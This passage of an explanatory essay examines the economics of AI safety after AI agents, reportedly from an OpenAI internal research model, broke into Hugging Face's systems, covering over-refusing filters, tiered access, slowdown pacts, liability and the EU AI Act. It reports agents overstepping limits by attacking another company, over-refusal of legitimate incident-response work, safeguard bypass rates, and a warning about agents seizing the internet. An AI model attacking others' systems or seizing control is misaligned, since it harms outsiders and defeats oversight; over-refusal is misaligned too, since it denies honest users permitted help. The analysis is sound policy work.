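OpenAI's growth did stall afterwards. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Customers leaving some time after the attack could explain this, but so could competition from Claude or the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could find out more by comparing renewal rates for business customers whose contracts ended just before and just after it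 disclosed the attack. If 90% of the first group renewed and only 80% of the second, the attack would be a likely reason. Even then, customers might have left out of fear for their own systems rather than concern for Hugging Face's.

### Safeguards that honest users pay for

Developers also train models to refuse requests that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and add filters that block such requests. These safeguards mostly protect people other than the user. They also inconvenience some honest users, because a biologist may ask the same question as a terrorist.

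Hugging Face had this problem while it was investigating the attack. Its security team asked commercial AI models to analyse the agents' commands and malicious code, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The company complains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It used GLM-5.2 instead, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and says its AI-assisted analysis took hours when such work usually takes days. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face had tried American models first. Fortune (2026) reports that the switch to a Chinese model received even more attention than the attack, which was probably bad publicity for the cautious American developers.

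Wrongful refusals, like the shopkeeper's false warnings, are hard to avoid because real danger is rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of the rest will block about 105 innocent requests for each malicious one it stops (these numbers are also invented). The filter annoys everyone it blocks, including the malicious users, who are customers too, while the people it protects may never learn that it exists.

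Real filters can be much more precise. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters built mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They would have raised the share of refusals in Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a much cheaper version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

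These are Anthropic's own averages, and they can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If biology made up 1% of the traffic and all the wrongful refusals fell there, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean refusing 38% of biology questions. Even the newer filter would refuse 5% of them, or about one a day for a biologist who asks 20 questions a day, which is enough to annoy them. Most customers would notice nothing, so the filter would do little harm to a developer's business if biologists are a small part of it. It would do much more harm to a company that sells mainly to laboratories.

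Tiered access is one remedy. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI has opened a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to customers of a programme called Daybreak Red (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). The model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, so access to it is valuable to people who defend software. OpenAI can also sell that access, which offsets some of the cost of the safeguard.

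Vetting has its own problems. A company under attack needs help at once, so it would have to get approval before it knew it needed help. Independent researchers may find it harder than large security firms to prove who they are. An attacker could also steal an approved customer's login. Still, tiered access would probably have helped Hugging Face, an established company that could have applied in advance.

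Users who can't get approval may switch to an open model. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that such models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, and that people can sometimes remove their safeguards. A strict developer may therefore lose an honest customer while keeping a dangerous capability from attackers for only a few months. That delay helps if defenders use it to repair their software, but the developer gets almost none of the benefit.

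### Why ask rivals to slow down?

Competition also affects how long a developer is willing to wait before training or releasing a more capable model. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the most serious risks, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

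In September, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Otherwise, he warned, AI might be only six months to a year away from being able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet (Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)). Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

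A firm that believed safety was always profitable wouldn't need its rivals to slow down too, because it could slow down alone and win their customers. The table shows one firm's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, under two sets of invented numbers.

| What the firm does | Profit if its rival slows down | Profit if its rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down, and customers reward caution | 8 | 9 |
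| Carries on, and customers reward caution | 5 | 6 |
| Slows down, and customers reward speed | 8 | 3 |
| Carries on, and customers reward speed | 10 | 5 |

Whatever its rival does, the firm earns $3 billion more by slowing down if customers reward caution, and $2 billion more by carrying on if they reward speed. But if customers reward speed and both firms carry on, each earns $5 billion, when each could have earned $8 billion if both had slowed down. An agreement to slow down would help them only if customers reward speed, so a firm that says it needs one seems to believe that they do.

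Even a firm that profits from its own caution has reasons to want careful rivals. A rival's agents could break into its systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. The public and regulators may also blame the whole industry for one company's accident. A firm could therefore believe that customers reward safety and still call for everyone to slow down.

The reply explains why a firm would want its rivals to slow down, but not why it would wait for them. If caution benefits a firm, it should slow down first and ask the others to follow. Anthropic's revised policy makes pausing depend on its lead over rivals, which suggests that the company expects to lose something by pausing alone. Altman's position is more mixed. He wrote in August that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", and it did pause some of its training.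 But OpenAI later appealed for common standards, which suggests that it also expected to lose something by being cautious.

Both companies could also believe that customers pay for some kinds of safety and not others. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't leak its records, but it has much less reason to pay extra because the developer spent three more months making sure an unreleased model couldn't attack strangers. This is probably the most charitable way to reconcile Altman's argument at TED with his calls for coordination.

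Leading companies could benefit from a slowdown that keeps smaller rivals from catching up. That's a reason to look carefully at who would set the pace and which firms would have to follow it, but Amodei's warning could be correct even if Anthropic would profit from people believing it.

### What liability, audits and law add

If customers won't pay to protect outsiders, the law can make the developer pay for harming them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that isolating a test properly would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 1%, and that a break-in would do $50 million of damage to other companies. Isolation would then prevent $4.5 million of damage on average, more than twice its cost. A developer that never pays for the damage saves $2 million by skipping isolation, but if it has to pay in full, it will isolate the test.

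Liability works less well when victims don't sue or can't prove who was responsible. If the developer expects to pay for only one break-in in four, isolation saves it about $1.1 million on average, so the developer will again skip this $2 million precaution. This is one argument for penalties larger than the damage in any single case.

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes. The court could count many more violations. California also wants it to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which would matter far more than the fine. Florida goes further, asking a court to require independent oversight of new models.

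Even large payments come after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst disasters that Amodei describes. Audits can find a danger earlier. Under an audit requirement such as Illinois's, a developer can't keep outsiders away from its safety practices. In OpenAI's case, an auditor with access to its records could have counted the losses of control without waiting for a subpoena. But an auditor whom the developer selects and pays may be reluctant to lose a client, so the law also has to protect the auditor's independence.

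The European Union can act before anyone sues. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to the public, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million.

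But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model was primarily responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could argue that a developer's duties begin during development if the developer later sells the model, but this would be harder to argue for a model that is never released.
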